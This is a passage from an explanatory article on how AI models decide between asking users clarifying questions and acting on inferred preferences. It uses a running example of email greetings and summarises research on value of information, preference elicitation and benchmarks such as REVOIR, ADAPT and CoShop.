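How cautious the agent is depends on which option it values at zero and measures the others against. It falls back on that option unless every plausible version of the user's preferences favours another. If "Dear Sir or Madam" is the zero option, for example, the agent will leave out the greeting only if every version favours doing so. If leaving it out is the zero option, the agent needs the same agreement to include it.

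Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared several fallbacks, including staying put when the reward was very uncertain and aiming for the mix of terrain the robot would have crossed in training. Aiming for the training mix worked best, which they attribute to the test maps being much like the training map. It would be a bad choice for the court letter, because the assistant would write to the court the way it writes to clients. Staying put would mean leaving the letter unsent, which is safe only until the filing deadline. A better fallback is an ordinary formal letter, based on what courts generally expect.

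Another way to limit caution is to count missed opportunities as losses. Suppose an unfamiliar tile holds either gold worth 10 or mud worth -2, and going around is worth 0. An agent that plans for the worst case goes around. An agent can instead minimize its largest possible regret, meaning how much worse it does than the best available choice. That agent crosses the tile, because going around could forgo 10 while crossing could lose only 2. It would still use a greeting when writing to the court, since an unnecessary "Dear Sir or Madam" would harm the user far less than a missing one might.

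*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) applies this idea to training. Agents trained to do well on average can learn a goal that coincides with the intended one only in training, then pursue the wrong goal in new environments. In theory, minimizing the worst expected regret prevents this. In simulated grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, although they didn't always find the best policy.

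The agent can also ask. In *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018), the agent asks its designer to compare possible reward functions, choosing the comparisons that would tell it most about her goals. This worked substantially better in new environments than inferring her goals from a single reward function. The agent that asks a mentor for help has a stronger guarantee. Under standard assumptions, it does nearly as well as the mentor and gradually needs less help, even when some mistakes are irreparable. But that guarantee depends on the mentor knowing what to do. If the user has never written to a court either, the assistant would do better to look up the court's rules before asking her.

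## When is it better to ask than to act?

A question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the assistant does and the improvement would justify the interruption. Suppose the assistant is drafting the email to the client. Let *p* be the probability that the user's preference for no greeting covers this client. Leaving out the greeting has a value of 1 if the preference applies and −*L* if it doesn't. Keeping the greeting is the default and has a value of 0. Asking reduces the value of the outcome by *c*, and the user answers truthfully.

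On average, leaving out the greeting is worth

$$p - (1-p)L$$

If the assistant asks first, it leaves out the greeting only when the user confirms that she wants this. It then gains 1 with probability *p*, never suffers the loss, and always pays for the question, so asking is worth

$$p - c$$

Asking is better than keeping the default when *p* is greater than *c*. It is better than acting when the expected loss from acting, (1 − *p*)*L*, is greater than *c*, which means

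$$p < 1 - \frac{c}{L}$$

Suppose leaving the greeting out of an email to a client does ten times as much harm when the user wanted it as it does good when the user didn't (*L* = 10), and asking does half as much harm as that good (*c* = 0.5). If *p* is the probability that the user wants the greeting left out, the assistant should keep it when *p* is below 0.5, ask when *p* is between 0.5 and 0.95, and leave it out when *p* is above 0.95.

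A missing greeting does less harm in a note to a colleague. If *L* is only 0.4, the most the assistant can lose by acting is less than the loss from asking, so asking is never the best choice. The assistant should act if *p* is above *L*/(1 + *L*), or 0.286, and otherwise keep to the default.

If the user's three messages merely came up in her work, her habit has a 0.333 chance of covering a client and a 0.667 chance of covering a colleague outside the team. The assistant should therefore greet the client and leave out the greeting for the colleague, without asking about either. It should ask about the colleague only if a missing greeting would do more harm there, for instance if *L* were 10.

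### When an answer is worth most

The value of information is what the answer is worth before subtracting the cost of the question. If the assistant would otherwise have kept the greeting, the answer gains it *p* on average. If it would have left out the greeting, the answer saves it (1 − *p*)*L*. The value of information is the smaller of the two:

$$\text{VoI} = \min\big(p,\; (1-p)L\big)$$

The user's answer is worth most when acting and the default are equally good. For the client, that is at *p* = 0.909, where the answer is worth 0.909. At *p* = 0.5, where the assistant is least certain what the user wants, the answer is worth only 0.5. An assistant that asks whenever it is unsure will therefore ask some of the wrong questions.

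Some uncertainty makes no difference to the decision. In an example from *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), an agent doesn't know which of two orderings describes a user's preferences, but the same apartment is best under both, so it has no reason to ask. In an example from *From Questions to Decisions* (2026), an agent plans a blend of ingredients without knowing the current prices of glucose syrup and maltose. Both prices lower the best possible profit, but once the agent knows everything else, only the maltose price changes which blend is best, so it gains nothing by asking about the syrup.

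An answer can also matter because it gives the agent permission, for instance to complete a purchase. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) lists changing what the agent is authorized to do as one way an answer can be valuable.

### Thresholds in an early assistant

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) traces the value of information to work by Dennis Lindley in 1956 and Ronald Howard in 1966. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz of Microsoft used expected values to set thresholds between acting, asking and doing nothing. His example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings from their email.

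When a user opened a message, LookOut used its words to estimate the probability that she wanted to see her calendar or make an appointment. It had trained on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar. Horvitz gave each option one value for a user who wants the service and another for a user who doesn't. The average value of each option is therefore a straight line when plotted against the probability that she wants the service, and the program should choose the option whose line is highest at the estimated probability. The thresholds are the probabilities at which the highest line changes. In the email case, as the probability goes from 0 to 1, the value of acting rises from −10 to 1, the value of asking rises from −0.5 to 0.5, and the default stays at 0.

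Above the upper threshold, LookOut opened the calendar and filled in what it could. Between the thresholds it asked, either in a dialog box or through an animated character that understood spoken replies such as "yeah" and "go away". Below the lower threshold it did nothing unless the user clicked its icon. Users could change the default values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds themselves.

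Horvitz notes that the values depend on the circumstances. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone concentrating on another task, so the program should require a higher probability that it is wanted before opening it. A user in a hurry loses more if the program fails to help, which lowers the threshold. LookOut also acted cautiously when it was unsure of the details. If it could tell which week a message referred to but not which day, it showed the whole week. An email assistant could similarly open with "Good morning", which is less curt than no greeting and less stiff than "Dear Ms Okafor".

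Even a useful offer can come at a bad moment. Horvitz measured how long people spent reading a message before they opened the calendar. This time increased with the length of the message, up to a point, so LookOut delayed its offers accordingly. The paper describes the design but doesn't test whether the thresholds made the program more useful than simpler rules would have.

### Later messages and corrections

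So far the answer has applied to only one email. Suppose the assistant asks whether clients in general should get a greeting, and the answer also applies to 20 later messages. The burden of asking is then spread over 21 messages, or about 0.024 per message.

| | Keep the default | Ask | Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 10, one message | below 0.5 | 0.5 to 0.95 | above 0.95 |
| *L* = 10, 20 later messages too | below 0.024 | 0.024 to 0.998 | above 0.998 |
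| *L* = 0.4, one message | below 0.286 | never | above 0.286 |
| *L* = 0.4, 20 later messages too | below 0.024 | 0.024 to 0.940 | above 0.940 |

The assistant should now ask about clients at *p* = 0.333, and about colleagues too, even though a missing greeting does them little harm. This assumes the assistant remembers the answer, the user doesn't change her mind, and the assistant would otherwise learn nothing from the later messages.

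Asking questions still has a downside when the agent can reuse the answers. *Learning What to Ask for Tomorrow* (2026) tests a web agent that learns preferences for use in later tasks. When the agent ignored the penalty for asking questions, it did slightly better on the tasks but asked 1.79 times as many, and it did worse overall once the penalty was subtracted.

The assistant may also be able to find the answer itself, for instance in the user's sent folder. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) calculates how many times an agent should search without success before it interrupts a person. In one example, the agent should ask at once if the penalty for asking is at most 1.5 units, after three failed searches if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

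If the user reads the draft before it goes out, she can correct it instead of answering a question. Suppose she corrects every wrong greeting, and each correction takes the same effort, *k*, whichever way the greeting was wrong. The assistant should write the version more likely to be right, and the expected effort of correcting it is *k* times the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*, which is at most half of *k*. A question is therefore worth asking only if it takes less than half the effort of a correction, so the assistant should usually just show her a draft.

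This changes if she sometimes misses mistakes. Suppose each correction is a loss of 0.2, and she notices 90% of missing greetings but never deletes a greeting she didn't want. The average loss from wrongly leaving out a client's greeting is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 10, or 1.18. The assistant should act if *p* is above 0.576, compared with 0.95 if she never reads drafts. It should ask only if *p* is between 0.5 and 0.576.

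Users may also reply with something like "whatever you think", which takes them effort but gives the assistant no information. If one reply in five is like this, then with *L* = 10, *c* = 0.5 and no corrections, the range in which the assistant should ask shrinks to between 0.625 and 0.938.

### Estimating the value with a language model

An assistant has to estimate how likely a user is to want each possible thing. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to make these estimates. The model assigned probabilities to the things a user might want, predicted how the user might answer each possible question, and re-estimated the probabilities for each answer. It asked the best question if the expected improvement in its final choice outweighed the burden of asking, and otherwise it acted.

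One test by Dong and colleagues mixed two guessing games. The agent had to either identify an animal from a set of 100, where a correct answer was worth 1, or diagnose one of 15 diseases, where a correct answer was worth 10. A rule such as "ask until 90% confident" ignores this difference in stakes. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and a penalty of 0.05 per question, the value-of-information method scored 5.01, compared with 3.65 for the best alternative, even though the researchers had tuned the alternatives for each penalty.

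At higher costs, the method did worse than the best alternative, scoring 1.38 against 2.28 when a question cost 0.10. When a question cost 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that asked nothing would have scored 0. An agent that asks only when it expects the benefit to exceed the cost won't lose on average if its estimates are accurate, so the model must have overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues found that the model's probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases.

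An agent can also ask poor questions if it measures the wrong kind of improvement. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adapted a value-of-information method that looked for questions likely to raise the probability of the leading interpretation, but didn't estimate how much they would improve the final result. With the same limit on how much it could ask, it chose less valuable questions than agents that simply worked within the limit. The comparison covered three GPT models and only one setting of the method, so it is weak evidence about methods that do estimate improvement in the final result.

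### REVOIR

REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues published in September 2026, estimates the value of both asking and acting. It first has a language model propose several things the user might mean, usually five, and rate how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then turns the ratings into a probability for each possible meaning.

To value acting, REVOIR drafts a response and has the model score it against each possible intent. The average of these scores, weighted by the probabilities and less any cost to the user, is *R*. If the user can correct the response, acting has a further benefit, because the correction leads to a better second attempt. In simplified form,

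$$V_{\text{act}} = R + P_{\text{cor}}\,(R' - C_{\text{cor}})$$

where *P*_cor is the chance of a correction, *R*′ is the expected value of the second attempt and *C*_cor is the cost of writing the correction. REVOIR sets *P*_cor to 1 minus the probability of the likeliest intent, so it expects more corrections when it is less sure what the user wants.

To value asking, it drafts several questions and predicts the user's answer to each one under each possible intent. It then updates its belief for each answer and works out how well it could act. This gives

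$$V_{\text{ask}} = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}\text{ after the answer}\big] - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}$$

REVOIR asks if *V*_ask is higher than *V*_act, and otherwise acts.

The first test, CondAmbigQA, uses questions with several possible meanings. For example, "Who played Santa in Miracle on 34th St?" could refer to the 1947 film or a remake. GPT-4o-mini simulated a user who had one meaning in mind, and a language model graded the final answers from 0 to 1. The table shows results for a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first when the agent's answer ended the conversation and then when the user could correct it.

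| Method | Questions (answer final) | Score | Questions (user can correct) | Corrections | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| answer at once | 0 | 0.495 | 0 | 0 | 0.495 |
| ReAct: reason briefly, then ask or answer | 3.80 | 0.541 | 4.45 | 0.64 | 0.568 |
| ask until certain enough | 3.86 | 0.522 | 9.91 | 1.95 | 0.541 |
| weigh reduced uncertainty against cost | 1.96 | 0.526 | 2.24 | 1.39 | 0.560 |
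| REVOIR | 1.94 | 0.537 | 1.00 | 1.25 | 0.564 |

With this model, ReAct's answers were slightly better than REVOIR's, but ReAct asked about twice as many questions when its answer was final. REVOIR was the only method in the table that asked fewer questions when the user could correct it. With larger models and no corrections, REVOIR gave better answers than ReAct. Answers from the two methods based on uncertainty were nearly as good, but with GPT-5.4-mini these methods asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as REVOIR.

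This test penalized questions unrealistically. The penalty depended only on the length of each message, and there was no penalty for a question of up to 100 words with an answer of up to 50. The agent could ask up to ten questions, and the penalty did not increase with each one, though a real user would probably have lost patience by the tenth.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also varied how much GPT-5.4-mini reasoned before each step under ReAct. Above the "low" setting, it asked very few questions, and its answers improved only a little and unevenly. They saw similar trends in other reasoning models and concluded that the extra reasoning went into improving the answer instead of considering whether to ask.

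But asking less isn't always a mistake. When Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite reasoned more and answered at once, it did better than all the methods that asked questions. It tended to cover several meanings in one long answer, and the grading didn't penalize length. For example, it listed four versions of the Santa story with the actor in each. An assistant can often answer a factual question this way, but it can't send a client two versions of the same email. The models in these experiments were also small, so the largest current models may behave differently.

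### Asking about breakfast

The second test, *ADAPT* (Patel, Puig and colleagues, 2025), is closer to the email case because it involves a user's preferences. An agent prepares breakfasts, such as an omelet or toast and coffee, in a text simulation of a household. The test has 8 tasks and 16 invented users. Each user has about 14 preferences, such as non-dairy milk or drinks before food, and an average of 5.5 of them matter for a given task. A language model answers the agent's questions on the user's behalf, and code checks which preferences the finished breakfast satisfies.

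All the agents in the table used Llama-3.1-70B. The results are for users the agents had not trained on or seen as examples.

| Agent | Preferences satisfied | Questions per task |
|---|---|---|
| never asks | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.8% | 2.4 |
| trained to ask (Reflection-DPO) | 42.9% | 9.5 |
| asks before every action | 50.8% | 22.4 |
| REVOIR, no example users | 49.5% | 2.2 |
| REVOIR, with example users | 56.0% | 2.0 |
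| knows the preferences | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR did roughly as well with about two questions as an agent that asked 22, and it did better when it could see other users' preferences. Patel and colleagues found that the agent that always asked did so needlessly about things it could check itself, such as whether the stove was on medium heat. Even the agent that had access to the preferences made mistakes, such as toasting bread without buttering it.

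The value-of-information rule doesn't explain all of REVOIR's advantage. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version used the same rule but assigned probabilities to complete sets of preferences, and without example users it satisfied only 33% to 36% of new users' preferences, no better than ReAct. Example users helped both versions by giving the agent a better prior.

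REVOIR looks only one question ahead, so it can miss a question that is useful only when combined with a second. In ADAPT, it also had to ask all its questions before it started cooking, while the other agents could ask as they went.

REVOIR was tested only with simulated users. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had nine people read conversations from the first test and judge whether the final answer would have satisfied them. They agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 cases, but in only 8 of the 18 cases where the simulated user rejected the answer. Real users may therefore correct an assistant less often than the simulation suggests, either because they are satisfied or because they don't notice the mistake. In a further test, simulated users brushed off one request in five with replies like "Just go with your best guess", and REVOIR still did well. That test didn't cover people who misremember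 what they want or change their minds.

### Users with unusual tastes

A prior based on what most people want is wrong for unusual users, and the decision rule can keep the assistant from discovering this. If few people skip greetings with clients, *p* is low, and the assistant greets every client without asking the user. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) studies who is worse off under this kind of rule.

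One example is an assistant that helps people write email. Some users like long, polite messages and others like short, direct ones. The assistant can't ask which type a user is, but it can ask whether an email should begin with a salutation and infer the user's other preferences from the answer.

In their model, a user has *n* yes-or-no preferences. She belongs to one group with probability *α* and to the other with probability 1 − *α*. The two groups start with opposite preferences on everything, and each preference then flips with probability *ε*, which is below one half. The assistant knows these probabilities. It asks about *k* of the preferences and guesses the others. If *B* guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

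$$U = n - k - B$$

so a question costs as much as one wrong guess.

Suppose the groups are equally large and *n* is 10. Without a question, the assistant gets half the preferences right, for an average utility of 5. After one question, it can assume that the other nine preferences match the answer. Each of these guesses is wrong with probability 2*ε*(1 − *ε*), so the average utility is

$$9\,\big(1 - 2\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)\big)$$

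Asking the user one question is better than asking none if *ε* is below one third. Above that, her view on salutations reveals too little about her other preferences to justify asking.

When one group is much larger, asking may lower average utility even if the groups are perfectly distinct. Suppose 90% of users like polite emails, *n* is 6 and *ε* is 0. If the assistant asks nothing and always writes politely, each majority user gets 6 points and each minority user gets 0, for an average of 5.4. If it asks one question, everyone gets 5. For every minority user who would gain 5 points from the question, nine majority users would lose 1 each, so an assistant that maximizes average utility will never ask.

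Park and colleagues then give more weight to users who do badly. They measure welfare as

$$W = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{\text{users}} U^{\,1-\gamma}\Big]$$

At *γ* = 0 this is ordinary total utility, and larger values of *γ* put more weight on the worst-off users. When preferences vary little within a group, a moderate increase in *γ* makes it worthwhile to ask more questions. The assistant may also hedge by combining features that suit each group, such as a greeting followed by a very short message.

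If *γ* becomes very large, however, the best number of questions falls again, eventually to zero. As long as preferences can flip, there may be a user for whom every guess is wrong. Her utility is 0 however many questions she answers, because each question prevents one wrong guess but lowers her utility by as much as that guess would have. Asking therefore doesn't help if only the worst possible outcome counts.

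To see whether real preferences behave similarly, Park and colleagues used data from 5,000 people who had ranked ten kinds of sushi. They counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree determined which kinds to ask about, and the program guessed the rest from the answers. Each question reduced a person's utility by 0.3 times as much as a wrong guess. Average utility was highest with four questions, but substantial inequality remained because the guesses were more accurate for people with common tastes. The best number of questions rose to nine at *γ* = 5 and to all ten at *γ* = 10, which gives everyone the same utility of 7.

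The sushi test supports the claim that more concern for inequality can justify more questions. But nobody in the test answered an assistant's questions, and the program could read each preference from the data without error. Park and colleagues also assume that a question burdens every user equally, although someone who is unsure what she likes may find it much harder to answer.

Their model covers a single task, and they leave assistants that remember users to later work. In the example with six preferences, asking would be worthwhile if the assistant remembered the answer for just one more email. Over two emails, users get an average total utility of 10.8 without a question, while every user gets 11 with one question, so asking is better on average as well as for the minority.

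## Which question should the agent ask?

In the email example, the assistant could ask the user whether she also skips greetings with colleagues outside her team, or it could ask whether she also skips them with clients. It would learn equally much about her preference from either answer, but one would be more useful for writing the next email.

Researchers usually measure how much a question tells an agent by its expected information gain. The calculation starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If *p*(*h*) is the probability of scope *h*, the entropy is

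$$H = -\sum_h p(h)\log_2 p(h)$$

Handa, Gal and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models*, define the expected information gain of a question *q* as the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it:

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_y p(y \mid q)\,H_{\text{after } y}$$

Suppose the user's three messages merely came up in her work, so each scope still has a probability of one third and the entropy is log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The assistant asks whether the preference also covers colleagues outside the team. A "no" has a probability of one third and leaves only the team, so no uncertainty remains. A "yes" has a probability of two thirds and leaves the company and the full contact list equally likely, which is one bit of uncertainty. On average 0.667 bits remain, so the assistant gains 0.918 bits by asking.

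Asking about clients gains exactly as much. A "yes" has a probability of one third and settles the matter, while a "no" leaves the team and the company equally likely.

Suppose the next message goes to a colleague outside the team. As before, leaving out the greeting is worth 1 if the user wants that and −10 if she doesn't, keeping it is worth 0, and asking a question subtracts 0.5. Without an answer, the assistant would keep the greeting, because leaving it out has an expected value of 0.667 − 0.333 × 10, or −2.667.

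| Question | Answer | Probability of the answer | Chance the habit covers this colleague | Best choice | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Also for colleagues?" | yes | 0.667 | 1 | no greeting | 1 |
| "Also for colleagues?" | no | 0.333 | 0 | greeting | 0 |
| "Also for clients?" | yes | 0.333 | 1 | no greeting | 1 |
| "Also for clients?" | no | 0.667 | 0.5 | greeting | 0 |

In the bottom row, leaving out the greeting would be worth 0.5 − 0.5 × 10, or −4.5, so the assistant keeps it. The question about colleagues is therefore worth 0.667 − 0.5 = +0.167, and the question about clients is worth 0.333 − 0.5 = −0.167, so the assistant should ask about colleagues. If it could only ask about clients, it would do better to write "Hi" without asking.

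Both questions have an information gain of 0.918 bits regardless of who the next recipient is or how much a missing greeting matters, but their value depends on those two factors. If the next message goes to a client, the question about colleagues has no value, because the assistant would keep the client's greeting whatever the answer.

Information gain makes more sense when the agent doesn't know which tasks are coming. An assistant that will write to all 200 contacts for years has good reason to find out the exact scope. But it still needs another way to decide when to stop asking, since a bit of information has no fixed value to the user.

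Language models seem to be poor at telling which facts would change a plan. *From Questions to Decisions* gave four leading models 43 planning tasks in which a simulated person held back some facts. Some of these facts changed the best plan, and others had the same form but didn't. In one task, an early return time for vehicle 1 changed the best routes, but a similar limit on vehicle 2 made no difference. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't. They had a solver, so before asking about a possible fact, they could have tested whether it would change the plan.

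### Questions people can answer

So far we have assumed that the user always answers correctly. Roboticists had to drop that assumption early, because they ask people to compare movements that can look almost the same.

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues had a simulated car learn how a person wants it to drive by showing the person two possible drives and asking which was better. This is called active preference learning because the learner constructs the comparisons itself. Their method represents the preferences a person might have as a region and picks the comparison whose answer should rule out the most volume. It learned faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct new drives to ask about.

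However, removing volume can produce terrible questions. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast a person wants it to reach for a plate, with possible speeds from 0 to 10 metres per second. To halve the range, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which nobody can tell apart. The paper also proves that a choice between two identical movements gets the highest possible score under this method. Questions score higher when the robot can't predict the answer, and nobody can predict a choice between identical options.

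Information gain avoids this, because it can also be written as a difference between two kinds of uncertainty. With *y* for the answer and *ω* for the person's preferences,

$$\text{EIG}(q) = H(y \mid q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(y \mid \omega, q)\big]$$

The left-hand term is the robot's uncertainty about the person's answer, and the right-hand term is the uncertainty that would remain if the robot already knew her preferences. When the options are identical, the two terms are equal, so the gain is zero. *BED-LLM* (2025) gives an example with language models, in which people's favourite ice cream is hard to predict but asking about it reveals nothing about which films they like.

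The formula shows how much less useful an unreliable answer would be to the email assistant. Suppose the user answers the question about colleagues wrongly one time in five, perhaps because "colleagues" is vague and she is in a hurry. The assistant expects a "yes" 60% of the time, which is 0.971 bits of uncertainty, but 0.722 of those bits come from her mistakes. The information gain therefore falls from 0.918 bits to 0.249. The question's value falls to zero, because the assistant would keep the greeting whatever she said. Even after a "yes", the chance that the habit covers this colleague is 0.889, just below the 0.909 the assistant needs before it drops a greeting. "Should your note to Priya in accounts start with 'Hi Priya'?" is a narrower question, but she is much less likely to answer it wrongly.

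Bıyık and colleagues tested both methods on 15 people with simulated driving and throwing tasks, and on 12 people with a real robot. Each person answered 30 questions per task, half from each method. Participants found the questions chosen by information gain significantly easier in all three tasks. In the two simulated tasks, they also compared the behaviours the robot had learned and preferred those learned from the information gain questions. The groups were small, and the information gain method relies on a model of which choices people find hard.

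The paper also adds a stopping rule. The agent subtracts a penalty for the user's time from each question's information gain, and stops asking when the best remaining question scores below zero. The paper proves that this is optimal, but only for an agent whose aim is to gain information while taking little of the user's time. Someone has to decide how many bits a minute of that time is worth, and the agent may still ask for information that never affects what it does.

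### Letting a language model ask

The robots in these experiments chose questions that compared a few known features. Nobody has a list of the features that matter in a person's email or reading habits, but language models don't need one because they can ask about anything.

For GATE, a 2023 method in which a language model interviews the user, Li and colleagues simply told GPT-4 to ask something informative and easy to answer. They tried three kinds of question: open questions, yes-or-no questions, and invented borderline cases for the user to judge. Each of the 388 participants spent five minutes using one of these or an older method. Yes-or-no questions most consistently outperformed instructions that participants wrote themselves. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing instructions.

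Borderline cases help because they can reveal what a user's stated rule leaves out. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com or co.uk", then accepted an address ending in ".edu". The rule was an honest attempt, but it was incomplete.

Handa and colleagues' system, OPEN, chooses questions by calculation instead of relying on GPT-4 to judge what is informative. GPT-4 first lists ten features that might matter, such as whether an article discusses science, and ranks them to supply a prior. A Bayesian model then picks the comparison between two pairs of features that has the highest expected information gain. GPT-4 puts the comparison into ordinary language with sample articles, and the Bayesian model updates on the user's choice.

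About 40 people tried each version, and the researchers measured how quickly it learned to predict which of two *New York Times* articles a person would rather read. OPEN did best overall. The Bayesian model learned more from OPEN's comparisons than from those GPT-4 picked unaided. But when GPT-4 made the predictions, open questions worked far better than either kind of comparison, so much of OPEN's lead over a plain interview came from how it interpreted the answers. Some people complained about the plain interview. One said the chatbot seemed to have "its own 'agenda'", and another said it kept repeating the same question.

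OPEN's participants were not good at describing their own preferences either. Their rankings of the ten features by importance predicted their choices poorly, and the weights the system had learned from their comparisons predicted them better.

Other researchers teach the model a sensible order of questions instead of scoring each one. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to ask broad questions before specific ones, such as asking about film genres before directors.

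### What other users' answers reveal

One answer can reveal a user's other preferences, as in Park and colleagues' example of the salutation. *Cold-Start Personalization via Training-Free Priors from Structured World Models* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents PEP, a method based on this idea for users the assistant knows nothing about.

PEP first learns how preferences are related from the complete preference profiles of many people. In one version, it sorts people into types and learns what each type tends to want. It then asks a new user about one preference, updates its estimate of what sort of person she is, and uses that estimate to predict all her other preferences. For the next question, it usually picks the one whose answer should reveal the most about her type. After five questions, it passes the predicted profile to a language model, which writes the response.

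The researchers tested PEP with simulated users on medical, mathematical, social and common-sense questions. Each task had 20 to 30 preferences the agent could ask about, such as tone or level of detail, but a typical user cared about only two to four. The scores below run from 0, for a response that ignores the user's preferences, to 100, for one based on their true profile.

| Method | Medical | Mathematical | Social | Common sense |
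|---|---|---|---|---|
| small language model told to ask good questions | 22.3 | 29.1 | 31.4 | 18.2 |
| the same model trained by reinforcement learning | 71.4 | 76.2 | 71.3 | 55.2 |
| average preferences, no questions | 73.2 | 74.3 | 82.1 | 72.4 |
| PEP | 77.4 | 80.1 | 87.3 | 78.2 |

A baseline that asks no questions and gives everyone what the average user wants scored at least 72, and beat the trained model in three of the four domains. PEP's five questions added only four to six points. They matter most for people who are far from the average, but an assistant with good data about other users should expect each question to help less than it would without that data.

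PEP also adapted its questions to users' answers more often. When two users answered the same question differently, it asked them different follow-up questions 39% to 62% of the time, compared with 0% to 28% for the model trained by reinforcement learning, which asked everyone the same questions in mathematics. But PEP's advantage came mainly from using the links between preferences. It closed 24% of the gap left by using average preferences with five well-chosen questions and 21% with five random ones, so choosing well saved about one question. Without the links, even well-chosen questions barely did better than using average preferences.

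For the email assistant, this suggests putting more work into learning which habits go together than into finding the perfect question. However, the simulated users made the task easier by giving accurate answers from a fixed list, and Bose and colleagues accept that real answers would be noisier and less consistent.

### When the user has no preference to report

All these methods assume that the user has an answer. Bose and colleagues describe a pregnant woman who asks an assistant what to do about a headache. She doesn't know that she needs to avoid ibuprofen, so she can't tell the assistant. If the user in the email case has never thought about greetings for clients, she will probably still answer when asked, and the assistant may record a passing reaction as a settled preference.

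Psychologists have argued since the 1990s that people often construct preferences while choosing, rather than recalling ones they already have. *Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turns this idea into a model called CoPref, which borrows a distinction from economics between three kinds of product feature. People can state what they want for a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see some options before they can say what they want for an experience feature, and they need an explanation for a credence feature, such as the difference between two fabrics.

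To check this, they asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Participants could answer straight away, ask to see options, or ask for an explanation. Every participant needed help with at least one feature. They stated a preference in 85% of cases after seeing options and in 75% after an explanation. The same feature could be easy for one person and hard for another, so an assistant can't rely on a fixed list of features to explain.

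These percentages count the people who could write something down after getting help, which is an easy standard to meet. Nobody checked whether they would give the same answer a week later or after seeing different sweaters.

In CoShop, the benchmark built on this model, a shopping assistant has up to five turns with a simulated customer and then recommends five items. Each customer has a target item, taken from a real person's history, but at first knows only a few of the features that distinguish it. The customer needs the right kind of help to learn about the others. The assistant succeeds only if the customer picks the target from the list. The table shows how often that happened and the median number of questions the assistant asked, averaged over the three domains.

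| Model | Clothes | Films | Books | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 56% | 21% | 6% | 9.0 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42% | 46% | 20% | 7.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37% | 35% | 11% | 8.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 33% | 15% | 1% | 9.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26% | 23% | 8% | 6.5 |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time on average when every preference was stated at the start, compared with 27.6% here, so searching wasn't the difficulty. The lack of information at the start was only part of it. GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% when questions alone could bring out every preference, and 27.7% when some preferences needed options or explanations.

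None of the five models explained technical features without being asked, although their instructions described the three kinds of feature. GPT-5.2 used a fifth of its questions to confirm things customers had already said. The models showed plenty of items but described them by features the customer already knew about. When Saracay and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 mini's descriptions with full ones from the catalogue, its success rate rose from 36% to 46%. All five models are older than the best ones of late 2026, but giving full descriptions doesn't depend on a better model.

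So an assistant should often show or explain something before it asks. For the message to the client, it could show the user two openings side by side, one with "Dear Ms Okafor" and one without, because she can react to those more easily than she can answer a question about her policy on greetings. For the letter to the court, it should first tell her what courts expect, because otherwise she would only be guessing.

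CoShop still doesn't cover the hardest version of the objection. Its customers discover exactly the preference that their target item implies, however the assistant presents the options, and they never change their minds. A real user might accept whichever version of the client email she sees first, with or without a greeting. In that case she has no hidden preference for the assistant to find. It can follow her choice for this email, but it shouldn't treat the choice as strong evidence of what she'll want for the next client. *AcCoRD* (2026), another shopping benchmark, goes a little further by giving its simulated users some preferences that no product can satisfy and others that they will trade away, though this leaves them less satisfied.

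### Showing the user the inferred rule

The assistant could write down the rule it has inferred and let the user change it, instead of asking a question. "You skip greetings with everyone at the company" is quick to read, and she can replace "everyone at the company" with "my team". If she knows her own rule, her response tells the assistant which of the three scopes is right, which provides the full 1.585 bits.

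The extra information has value if the next two messages go to a colleague and a client. Before subtracting the user's effort, the question about colleagues is worth 0.667, all of it from the message to the colleague, because neither answer would lead the assistant to drop the client's greeting. The edited rule is worth 0.667 for the colleague's message and 0.333 for the client's, or 1 in total. The assistant should therefore show the rule unless checking it takes the user at least 0.333 more effort than answering the question.

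*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) tested this kind of editing with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. A language model first listed reasons for choosing each option, then condensed them into ten dimensions, such as privacy for the dilemmas and emotional depth for the films. This step alone made predictions 8.1 percentage points more accurate for dilemmas, and 6.8 points more accurate for films, than predictions based on ten random dimensions.

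Some participants also saw three inferences in plain language after each of their 20 choices. One group could keep or remove each inference, and another could re-rate it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The table compares predictions that used this feedback with predictions from the choices alone. It also shows which summary of their preferences people liked better. A positive score favours the summary that used their feedback.

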